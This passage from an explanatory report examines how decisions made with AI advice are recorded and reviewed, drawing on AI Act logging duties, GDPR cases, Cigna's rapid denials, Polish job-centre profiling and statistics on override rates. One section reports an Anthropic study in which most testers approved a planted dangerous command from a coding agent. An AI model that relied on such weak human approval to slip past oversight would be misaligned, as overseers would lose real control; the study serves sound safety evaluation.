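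The explanatory notes argue for the change on the grounds that someone who looks up a record improperly is unlikely to type an honest justification, and that police systems have technical difficulty capturing one. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023) had already described the justification as the hardest part of the log to automate and said that misconduct investigations rarely used it. Some off-the-shelf police systems had no way for officers to enter a justification. *The UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (Cochrane, 2022), a sceptical review of an earlier bill with the same change, quotes the government's view that the justification "holds limited value in maintaining accountability".

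The government is probably right about the officer who looks up a former partner. That officer will give a bland reason, and investigators will rely on the name and time in the log, which forces may use in internal disciplinary hearings. But a false justification can still be useful because investigators can check it. If an officer cites a burglary inquiry unconnected to the person they looked up, the entry is evidence that they lied. It's also possible that investigators rarely used the justifications because systems collected them so badly.

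The argument against requiring reasons is even weaker for decisions about claims. Police officers may need to consult large amounts of data quickly, so giving a reason for each lookup is a burden. But a caseworker opens an investigation into a particular claimant once, and the claimant needs to know the reason to dispute it. Most caseworkers have nothing to hide, so the possibility that some are dishonest has little bearing on whether to ask them for reasons.

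### Reasons written at the time

In American administrative law, as Brandes recounts, courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, a rule the Supreme Court restated in 2020. The agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one. Otherwise, people who challenge a decision would have to respond to reasons that kept changing.

The same concern applies to a single caseworker. If the investigation finds an overpayment, the caseworker may sincerely remember being suspicious from the start. If the claimant complains, the caseworker has a motive to find a better reason than the score. Either account might be true, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. A reason typed at 10:17 on 12 May at least cannot have been influenced by anything the caseworker learned on 20 May. The caseworker should therefore record corrections and second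 thoughts in new, dated entries and leave the original unchanged.

A reason recorded soon after the decision can still be a rationalisation, since the caseworker usually types it after choosing and may take it from the screen. The claim page in the example displayed "Reported earnings differ from employer data". A caseworker who types "earnings mismatch" may have compared the figures or just repeated that line. If the record includes what the screen displayed, a reviewer can at least notice the resemblance. A reason that cites an amount found only in the wage statement is much better evidence that the caseworker read the statement.

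### Police reports drafted by AI

When the advice is a draft, the edits are part of the decision, and a reviewer can see them only if someone has kept the draft. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Draft One, a product from the police equipment company Axon that writes police reports from body-worn camera audio. The software left bracketed gaps for the officer to complete or delete. The officer edited the text, signed a statement that they had reviewed it, and copied it into the report. Once the officer closed the window, Draft One kept neither the first version of the draft nor any later one.

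An Axon product manager said that this was by design, because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF answers persuasively that drafts in a word processor record one author's thinking, whereas a Draft One report combines text from a company's software with text from an officer.

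The remaining logs showed whether an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but recorded nothing about the wording. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports that officers had written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the product's name.

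EFF gives the example of a report that says a suspect "made a threatening gesture". Draft One worked from audio alone, so the phrase was a guess if the software wrote it and eyewitness testimony if the officer added it. A defence lawyer would want to know which, but without the draft would have to rely on the officer's memory.

California has since required police to keep records of how they use AI to write reports. Its law SB 524 completed the legislative process on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, every report that officers produce with AI must carry a notice naming the program and a signature confirming that the officer reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person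 who used the AI and any footage the AI worked from. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer cannot treat the software's mistakes in it as things the officer said.

A reviewer who has the first draft and the final report can see what changed between them. The comparison is less reliable if the officer generated several drafts. Suppose the first draft does not mention a gesture, but the officer runs the software again and the second draft mentions it. A reviewer who has only the first draft and the final report would think the officer added the gesture to the report. An earlier version of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required agencies to keep all drafts.

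A benefits office that keeps every text the software generated and the letter the office sent does not need to record the caseworker's keystrokes. The generated texts show what the AI contributed, while keystrokes would mostly show how the caseworker types and hesitates.

### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes, who used altered test records to show how much a check of structure can miss, has also proposed what a complete record should contain. Brandes, an independent researcher working alone, wrote the record format, the test records and the checks. Under the proposal, a record is sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it (or learn why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses.

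| Question | Uses that need an answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, repeat, challenge |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, limit |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, repeat, challenge |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Explain, repeat, challenge |
| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four |
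| What does the result not establish? | Limit |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | Limit, challenge |
| Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can they not repeat? | Repeat |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge |

An ordinary case file is more likely to omit the seventh question than any other. Another office that sees "under investigation" on the file may treat it as proof that the claimant was overpaid, even though an investigation does not establish that.

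Brandes separates four properties that people often confuse. Conformance means that the record has the right form, which software can check. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a human reader has to judge. Fidelity means that the record is true, which can only be checked against evidence from outside it. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong.

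In the tests, the basic check of structure accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty, so conformance guarantees little. Brandes added checks for missing specialist fields, empty answers and contradictions, such as a rule that relies on evidence the record does not list. Together the four checks caught the defects in all 164 altered records, but this was bound to happen because Brandes had designed the defects with the checks in mind.

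Two further invented records passed every check. In one, Brandes rewrote a disputed decision about a data label as unanimous, and only a comparison with another system's log would have exposed the change. The other truthfully described a decision that misapplied its own rule. A reader who applied the rule to the listed evidence would get a different result and know where to object.

Brandes also examined 25 real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and to send those reasons to a public database. The database's form has room for full answers to four of the ten questions and partial answers to two. It has no place for the other four, including how to challenge the decision. The law does require platforms to give the affected user that information directly.

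In 18 of the 25 statements, or 24 under a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it had copied a date into a field so that the upload would work. The sample is small, nearly all of it comes from one day, and a language model did the grading, which Brandes then checked. But these entries, like the Saudi doctors' "CCCC", show that people can fill in a compulsory field without giving the required information.

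### The caseworker's record, second half

The remaining entries for the claim that scored 82, again invented, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| View before the score appeared | Software did not ask |
| Choice | Accepted: overpayment investigation opened, 12 May, 10:17 |
| Rule for following the score | Office guidance suggests an investigation above 75 |
| Authority | Caseworker decided alone; could have declined without approval |
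| Reason | "Claimant reported £640 for April, wage statement shows £910", typed at 10:17 |
| What the decision does not establish | That the claimant was overpaid |
| What it depends on | Both April figures being earnings |
| Repeatable | Score: yes, from stored inputs; caseworker's judgement: no |
| Challenge | Claimant may send evidence or ask for a second caseworker |
| Action that followed | Request for payslips sent, 13 May |
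| Later entry | 20 May: employer's letter read; £270 was repaid travel costs; investigation closed |

The caseworker's reason is specific and goes beyond the line on the screen, so they evidently read the wage statement. But their conclusion was wrong, because the extra £270 was not earnings, as the unopened letter would have shown. The caseworker can defend the decision by pointing to the office guidance, which favoured an investigation at that score.

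## Laws and technical standards that require such records

The EU's AI Act requires much less than the caseworker's record contains. Its detailed logging rules mostly concern how the AI system ran. The stronger reasons to record what the person did come from affected people's right to an explanation, data-protection law, and a few American rules on hospital software and employment.

### What the AI Act requires systems to log

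The Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems intended for a purpose listed in Annex III. These purposes include recruitment, performance evaluation, promotion and dismissal (Mondaq, 2026), as well as public authorities' assessment of entitlement to benefits. A benefits office in an EU country would therefore probably come under the Act. The software company would be the provider, which supplies the system, and the office would be the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

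Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. For most systems, the article does not specify which fields the logs must contain.

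Article 12 lists the fields that logs must contain for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not expressly require such records when a caseworker, recruiter or doctor acts on a score.

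The verifiers' names matter because Article 14 bars a deployer from acting on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that the check is disproportionate, so an exempt police force might have only one verifier to log.

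According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who search stored images for a suspect's face must also document each use in the police file and show it to the supervisory authorities on request. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the match alone. Under the documentation rule, the file in a case like Fargo's would have to mention the face recognition search, even if the department's leadership knew nothing about the system.

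Some researchers think Article 12 requires more records about people than its wording suggests. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a log of inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or whether anyone exercised oversight. It proposes logging transfers of authority, when a person checked the system, and who was responsible for the final decision.

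These fields are useful to a reviewer, but it is debatable whether the law requires them. The legislators expressly required verifiers' names for biometric systems, which suggests that they did not intend to require them for all systems. But the list of required records for biometric systems is only a minimum, and a deployer can hardly monitor a scoring tool without knowing how often staff reject its scores.

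AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends recording much more. Its non-binding *Records guide* (2025) describes a log for an AI system used in staff promotions. The log records which user took each action, the assessors' comments and notes, and the justification for each promotion. One aim is to detect discriminatory conduct early, so the log would be a check on the human resources team as well as on the software.

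### Oversight without a record of it

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and guard against automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

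None of these requirements obliges the caseworker to record a choice or a reason. A claim page with a working "decline" button could meet the requirement on overrides even if nobody ever used the button.

How much evidence an office needs will depend on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that methods will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. One possible checklist item is whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust AI too much, which an office could prove with a training certificate. To find out whether the training worked, the office would have to examine what staff did when the advice was wrong, which would require something close to decision records.

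### Six months of logs

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatic logs under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep.

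If the software company hosts the scoring model, it may have the only log of the inputs for a decision, while the benefits office has the log of who opened the claim and when. A reviewer would need both, so the office's contract should give it access to the company's logs.

Six months may be too short for a review. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal asked for explanations for years. An office that reasonably decides six months suits its system can delete the logs before a claimant discovers a mistake. Article 26(6) also covers only logs that the system generates automatically, so the office's ordinary rules for case files may apply to the caseworker's typed reason instead.

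### The right to an explanation

An organisation would struggle to comply with Article 86 of the EU AI Act without records, although the article doesn't mention them. Its main provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover safety systems in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply, and other laws can restrict it, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes.

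Suppose the benefits office had stopped the claimant's payments because of the apparent £270 discrepancy. To explain the part the score played, the office would need to know what the caseworker saw, what they opened and why they agreed. The Article 12 log might establish only that the model produced an 82. (Opening an investigation without stopping any payments might not trigger the right at all, because its effects on the claimant may not be significant enough.)

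The office might describe only its general procedure, for example that a caseworker examines every claim with a score above 75. BEUC, the European consumer federation, would consider that inadequate, because its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A claimant can do little with a description that would be the same for everyone. But Article 86 does not specify how detailed an explanation must be, so regulators and courts will have to decide.

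People can ask about a system's role in a decision only if they know it was used, so Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell them when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Employers must separately inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

### When the duties begin

The AI Act's logging and oversight duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

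If a system is already in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A benefits office that installed its model in 2026 and never changed the design significantly could therefore wait until then.

It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, takes effect. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the logging and oversight duties. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions the new regulation did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. On that reading, people can already demand explanations. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter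 III, so a deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. Deployers can avoid this dispute by preparing to answer requests now.

Under the new regulation, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documents from the authority that enforces the AI Act. If necessary, that authority must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. A claimant who suspects discrimination may therefore be able to get help from a body that has better access to the records than they do.

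### What the draft standards would add

Article 12 leaves providers to work out which events to log, and two technical standards are meant to help them. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how to log an AI system, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects that work to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

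Neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment on 28 May. Their catalogue entries give publication dates in mid-2027, about six months before the duties start for stand-alone systems.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, groups the triggers for a log entry under three headings.

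| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software error, unusual input, user's request and its outcome |
| Automated monitoring | Attack on the model, unwanted bias, decline in the model's fit to current data |
| Human oversight | Intervention or audit by a person |

An entry can include the time, source, type, content and severity of an event. The source may be a user, and one example event type is a user override. People can also add notes by hand. An entry could therefore record the caseworker's choice and even their reason. But providers decide which events to log according to risk, so the draft does not guarantee that either will be recorded.

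According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the information to log is mainly errors and how the system handled them, along with times, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user IDs. A reviewer could learn from such a log, for example, that a scoring service failed at 10:14 and recovered a minute later. VDE mentions no field for a decision-maker's reasons.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of the European standard prEN 18229-1, defines the purpose of traceability under Article 12 more narrowly. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct how the system was functioning, and to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

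That test does not cover the caseworker's judgement. If model version 3.2 was the approved version and was meant to score that kind of claim, the logs could pass whether the caseworker studied the file for an hour or looked only at the score of 82. Under the definition, the logs are also meant for authorities and providers, not the claimant. This makes sense for a product-safety standard, but an office that follows it may still be unable to explain any particular decision.

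Parts of the draft would still help reviewers. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a system could log a missing score as well as a displayed one. Where harm may be irreversible, it requires keeping records until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may take much longer than six months. The table of contents has a heading for the people involved in review only in the part on remote biometric identification, and Article 12 has the same limit.

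A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers retrospective review, tests for automation bias, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. Its contents list again places a separate documentation heading under remote biometric identification, while the general part on documentation covers only instructions for use and technical documentation. None of the headings points to a general record of the caseworker's choice and reasons, although the headings alone do not establish whether providers must log who overrode an output and why.

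ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft standard on audit trails for electronic health records, requires an entry whenever someone reads, creates, updates or archives patient data. Each entry must identify the user, the patient, the action and the exact time. The trail has to name staff because it exists partly to hold them to account for their use of private information. It would show which doctor opened a chart, though not necessarily what an AI system had advised.

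### Proving that a person was involved

Data-protection law gives organisations a reason to record human involvement in decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A decision with meaningful human involvement is not solely automated, so it falls outside Article 22. An organisation that relies on this must be able to prove the involvement, because the GDPR makes it responsible for demonstrating compliance.

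In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about her score from SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

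The judges were concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The borrower could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain it.

A caseworker's name on a file is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision. If an office cut off payments almost every time the score exceeded 75, a claimant could argue that the score was the real decision, even if their own caseworker had read the wage statement carefully. To answer this, the office would need records from many claims, including those where staff rejected a high score. The court did not set a percentage above which reliance on a score is too strong.

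Under the European data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in their data-protection impact assessment, a document that examines the risks of a planned use of personal data. Because that assessment describes the process as a whole, it can show that caseworkers are allowed to decline an investigation, but an office needs records of individual decisions to prove that they sometimes do.

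In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, in a package separate from Regulation 2026/1744. The proposal lists the conditions under which organisations may take fully automated decisions, and clarifies that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. If this became law, a lender might have less need to prove that a person was involved. A benefits office would gain less, because it does not decide claims under a contract.

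Britain changed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and organisations judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. It also relaxes the restrictions on many automated decisions that do not use sensitive data. Organisations making these decisions must still let people obtain human intervention and contest the decision, so they will need records that a second person can review.

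### American rules on hospitals and employers

A United States rule on hospital software is more explicit than Article 12 about recording who used the system. To obtain federal certification for electronic health record software, developers must let users give feedback on certain decision-support interventions, such as alerts and reminders. The software must be able to export a record of the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location.

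This would suit the kidney disease alert that doctors often overrode, since the export would include both their choice and their comments. But the feedback requirement covers interventions based on medical evidence, not predictions from trained models. It also applies to what the software can do and does not set how long hospitals must keep the data. In December 2025 the health department proposed broadly deregulating the certification programme, including changes to the decision support rule. Hospitals and developers should check the current text before relying on the list.

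Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years after the record is created or the employment decision is made, whichever is later. The regulations cover systems that help a person decide as well as those that decide alone. The data include the system's inputs and outputs, so an employer that uses a system to rank job applicants would have to keep each applicant's ranking and the information used to produce it.

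California's four-year retention period is eight times the AI Act's six-month minimum. It is long enough for the records to be useful in a dispute, since workers generally have three years to file a discrimination complaint with the state. But the duty covers only data that exist, so an employer who never asks recruiters why they followed a ranking will have no record of their reasons.

### Who must record what

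The AI Act dates in this table are for stand-alone systems, and older systems may have longer.

| Who | What they must record or keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU provider of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months; duty starts 2 December 2027 |
| EU deployer of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months; duty starts 2 December 2027 |
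| EU provider or deployer of remote biometric identification | The above, with times of use, database, matching input and verifiers' identities | At least six months; duty starts 2 December 2027 |
| EU police searching stored images for a face | Each use, in the police file | Article 26 sets no period for the file; duty starts 2 December 2027 |
| EU deployer explaining a decision under Article 86 | No set record, but enough to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No set period; start date open to dispute |
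| Organisation relying on human involvement under the GDPR | No set record, but enough to prove that the involvement was meaningful | No set period; applies now |
| US developer of certified health record software | Ability to export intervention, action, feedback, user, date and location | No set period; check status after the 2025 proposal |
| California employer | Data used in or produced by automated decision systems | Four years; applies now |
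| California police using AI to write reports | First draft and audit trail, under SB 524 | Draft: as long as the official report |

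## What reviewers can and cannot infer from the records

Records are much better at proving that nobody could have examined a case than at proving that somebody did. They have sometimes revealed careless approval. Still, many people expect logs to reveal whether human oversight is real. The German data-protection site datenschutz notizen, for example, says a bank's logs can show whether staff meaningfully assess an AI system's credit recommendations or simply approve them.

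### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis, and company doctors signed the resulting denials. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

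The 1.2-second average does not show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once, so some of the recorded times probably reflect one click on a whole batch. Doctors could also have studied some claims properly, but 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each total only 100 hours. Even if the doctors had spent all of that time on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed just 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total.

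Cigna denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Some of its members have since sued in California. According to The Hospitalist, they argue that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

The speed of the denials does not show how many were wrong, since a denial that nobody reviewed may still be correct. One of the patients was a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay and rejected a first appeal, but seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal this kind of denial, and PBS reports that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials American insurers issued in 2021. Successful appeals can prove that particular denials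 were wrong, but reviewers cannot use them to estimate the error rate for the rest.

### The Polish job centres

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Counsellors interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the profile the software proposed. They changed 0.58% of the profiles, according to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

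A reviewer can conclude from this figure that counsellors corrected at most 0.58% of profiles by changing the software's result. If the formula put 5% of people in the wrong profile, for example, at least 88% of those mistakes remained.

The counsellors did have opinions of their own, since almost half of them (49.3%) had changed at least one profile. Each change required a written justification, which took time, and the software warned them that it registered every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In 2014 there were also, on average, 234 unemployed people per counsellor. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affect how well staff can oversee an algorithm. A low override rate may therefore reflect conditions in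 the office more than the counsellor's own judgement.

The figure also misses any judgement that counsellors exercised before the software calculated a score. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. Some counsellors chose "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. They also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, which offered the least help, whatever the formula's result. If a counsellor does this by choosing answers that produce that profile, the record shows the counsellor agreeing with the software. To detect this, a reviewer would need to know what the person said as well as what the counsellor entered.

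### Why agreement rates mislead

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Users may be clicking through the prompts without reading them, but most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too.

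Reviewers cannot use the approval rate to distinguish between these explanations, because it does not reflect whether the advice was right. Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 claims and is right about 900 of them. Two caseworkers, Ana and Ben, each handle all of these claims and override the advice 60 times.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agree with the AI | 940 | 940 |
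| AI errors corrected | 50 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 | 55 |
| AI errors left in place | 50 | 95 |
| Final accuracy | 94% | 85% |

Both agree with the AI 94% of the time, but Ben makes 150 mistakes and Ana only 60. (Ana's accuracy matches the agreement rate only by coincidence.) The general rule for yes-or-no decisions is

final accuracy = AI accuracy + (errors corrected − right answers spoiled) / number of cases

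A caseworker who made 60 overrides could have an accuracy anywhere from 84%, if every override was a mistake, to 96%, if every override was a correction. A colleague who approved everything without looking would score 90%, higher than Ben. If the office treated a 6% override rate as proof of real oversight, it would pass Ben and fail the colleague.

Real people can resemble Ben more than Ana. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, with the advice wrong in 9.7% of all trials and correct in 20.8%. They had some ability to tell the difference, since they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But because most of the advice was correct, about two thirds of their overrides went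 against correct advice.

A change in the agreement rate is also hard to interpret. Some participants could see separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made participants more likely to follow the AI's overall advice. But the experimenters had arranged the examples so that the AI was no more accurate when the assessments agreed. An office that began showing staff similar assessments might see them follow the AI's advice more often and wrongly conclude that they had become better at recognising good advice.

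### Outcomes, prior judgements and planted errors

A reviewer who knows the right answer to each claim can fill in Ana and Ben's whole table. But the outcome of a single decision can mislead. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes good outcomes from good decisions, because outcomes partly depend on things the decision-maker cannot control. If a caseworker closes a claim after a careful check and the claimant turns out to have forged a payslip, the outcome is bad but the decision may have been reasonable.

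Reviewers also cannot tell from outcomes why Ana agreed with the AI 940 times. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that a person who agrees with an AI system may have relied on it or may have reached the same judgement independently. The usual solution is to record the person's judgement before showing the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also describes a method for data without these first judgements, which compares people who saw the advice with a control group who did not.

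Suppose the AI recommends investigating a claim. Of 100 caseworkers who cannot see the recommendation, 40 would close the claim, so the advice could change at most 40 decisions. If only 10 of 100 similar caseworkers who can see it close the claim, the advice has changed 30 of those 40 decisions, an acceptance rate of 75%. An office could make this comparison by hiding the recommendation from randomly chosen staff on some claims. The office would learn how strongly the recommendation influences the group, but not which caseworkers it influenced.

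The third method is to plant cases with a known answer. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

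This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97% rate, because every tester who approved the command made a mistake. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check, which it reports blocked 89% of the same commands. A benefits office running such a test would have to make sure a planted error could never reach a real claimant. Anthropic prevented real damage in its test by changing only the text on the screen.

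### When nobody learns the outcome

Planted cases are particularly useful because reviewers never learn whether many real decisions were right. If the caseworker closes a claim without investigating, nobody finds out whether the claimant was overpaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes ("labels") anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a detained defendant would have returned.

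Medicine has long had the same problem, known as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients receive the definitive examination, because doctors do not choose those patients at random.

Suppose the AI recommends that the benefits office investigate 1,000 claims. Staff investigate 600, find 300 overpayments, and close the other 400 without investigating them. Anywhere from none to all of those 400 claimants may have been overpaid, so the AI was right about between 300 and 700 of the 1,000 claims. Reviewers cannot narrow that range from the office's records alone.

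The missing outcomes are also the ones a reviewer most needs, because all 400 closed claims are overrides. If all of Ana's and Ben's overrides had closed claims, the office could not count how many errors either had corrected. It might notice that a larger share of Ana's investigations found an overpayment, but in a real office, where caseworkers handle different claims, that could also mean that her claims were easier.

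Statistical corrections can help if the records explain why staff investigated some claims and closed others. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) emphasises that these corrections become less reliable if staff knew something the records lack. For example, the child-welfare hotline workers whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had heard the calls. A worker might decline a report because the caller sounded confused about which family they meant. A statistical method that compares reports with similar scores would still treat the children in them as equally at risk.

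The most direct solution is to investigate a random sample of the cases that staff would have closed, but this would mean investigating people who had done nothing wrong. In child welfare, severe harm can come from either investigating or not investigating. An unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family, while *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that failing to identify a risk can lead to a child's death. A benefits office could use a lighter check, such as asking for one payslip.

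### Why one person's score is weak evidence

Even when outcomes are known, reviewers rarely have enough of them to judge one caseworker. If the AI is wrong about 10% of claims and a reviewer checks 60 of a caseworker's decisions, about six will involve an AI error. If the caseworker caught three of those six, the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) of about 19% to 81%. That range is too wide to show whether the caseworker catches most AI errors.

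The interval for a colleague who caught five of six errors runs from about 44% to 97%, so it overlaps heavily with the first. Luck alone can easily produce such differences. If 64 caseworkers each had a 50% chance of catching any given error and each faced six errors, on average one would catch all six, one would catch none and six would catch only one. A manager who ranked them by these results would see one excellent caseworker and several poor ones, even though all 64 were equally good.

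A reviewer would need about 96 AI errors, and therefore about 960 claims with known outcomes, to narrow the interval to between 40% and 60%. The model or the office's guidance might change before a caseworker had handled that many. A comparison between colleagues would also be fair only if the AI errors they faced were equally hard to spot, and some are much easier to spot than others.

Anthropic's test supports firmer conclusions about the group than about any one tester. Across 1,053 testers, the catch rate was 13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so for a tester who caught it, the same method gives an interval of about 21% to 100%. The test is good evidence that the prompts were a poor safeguard, but it provides almost no evidence about whether any particular tester was careless.

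### What a log cannot prove about itself

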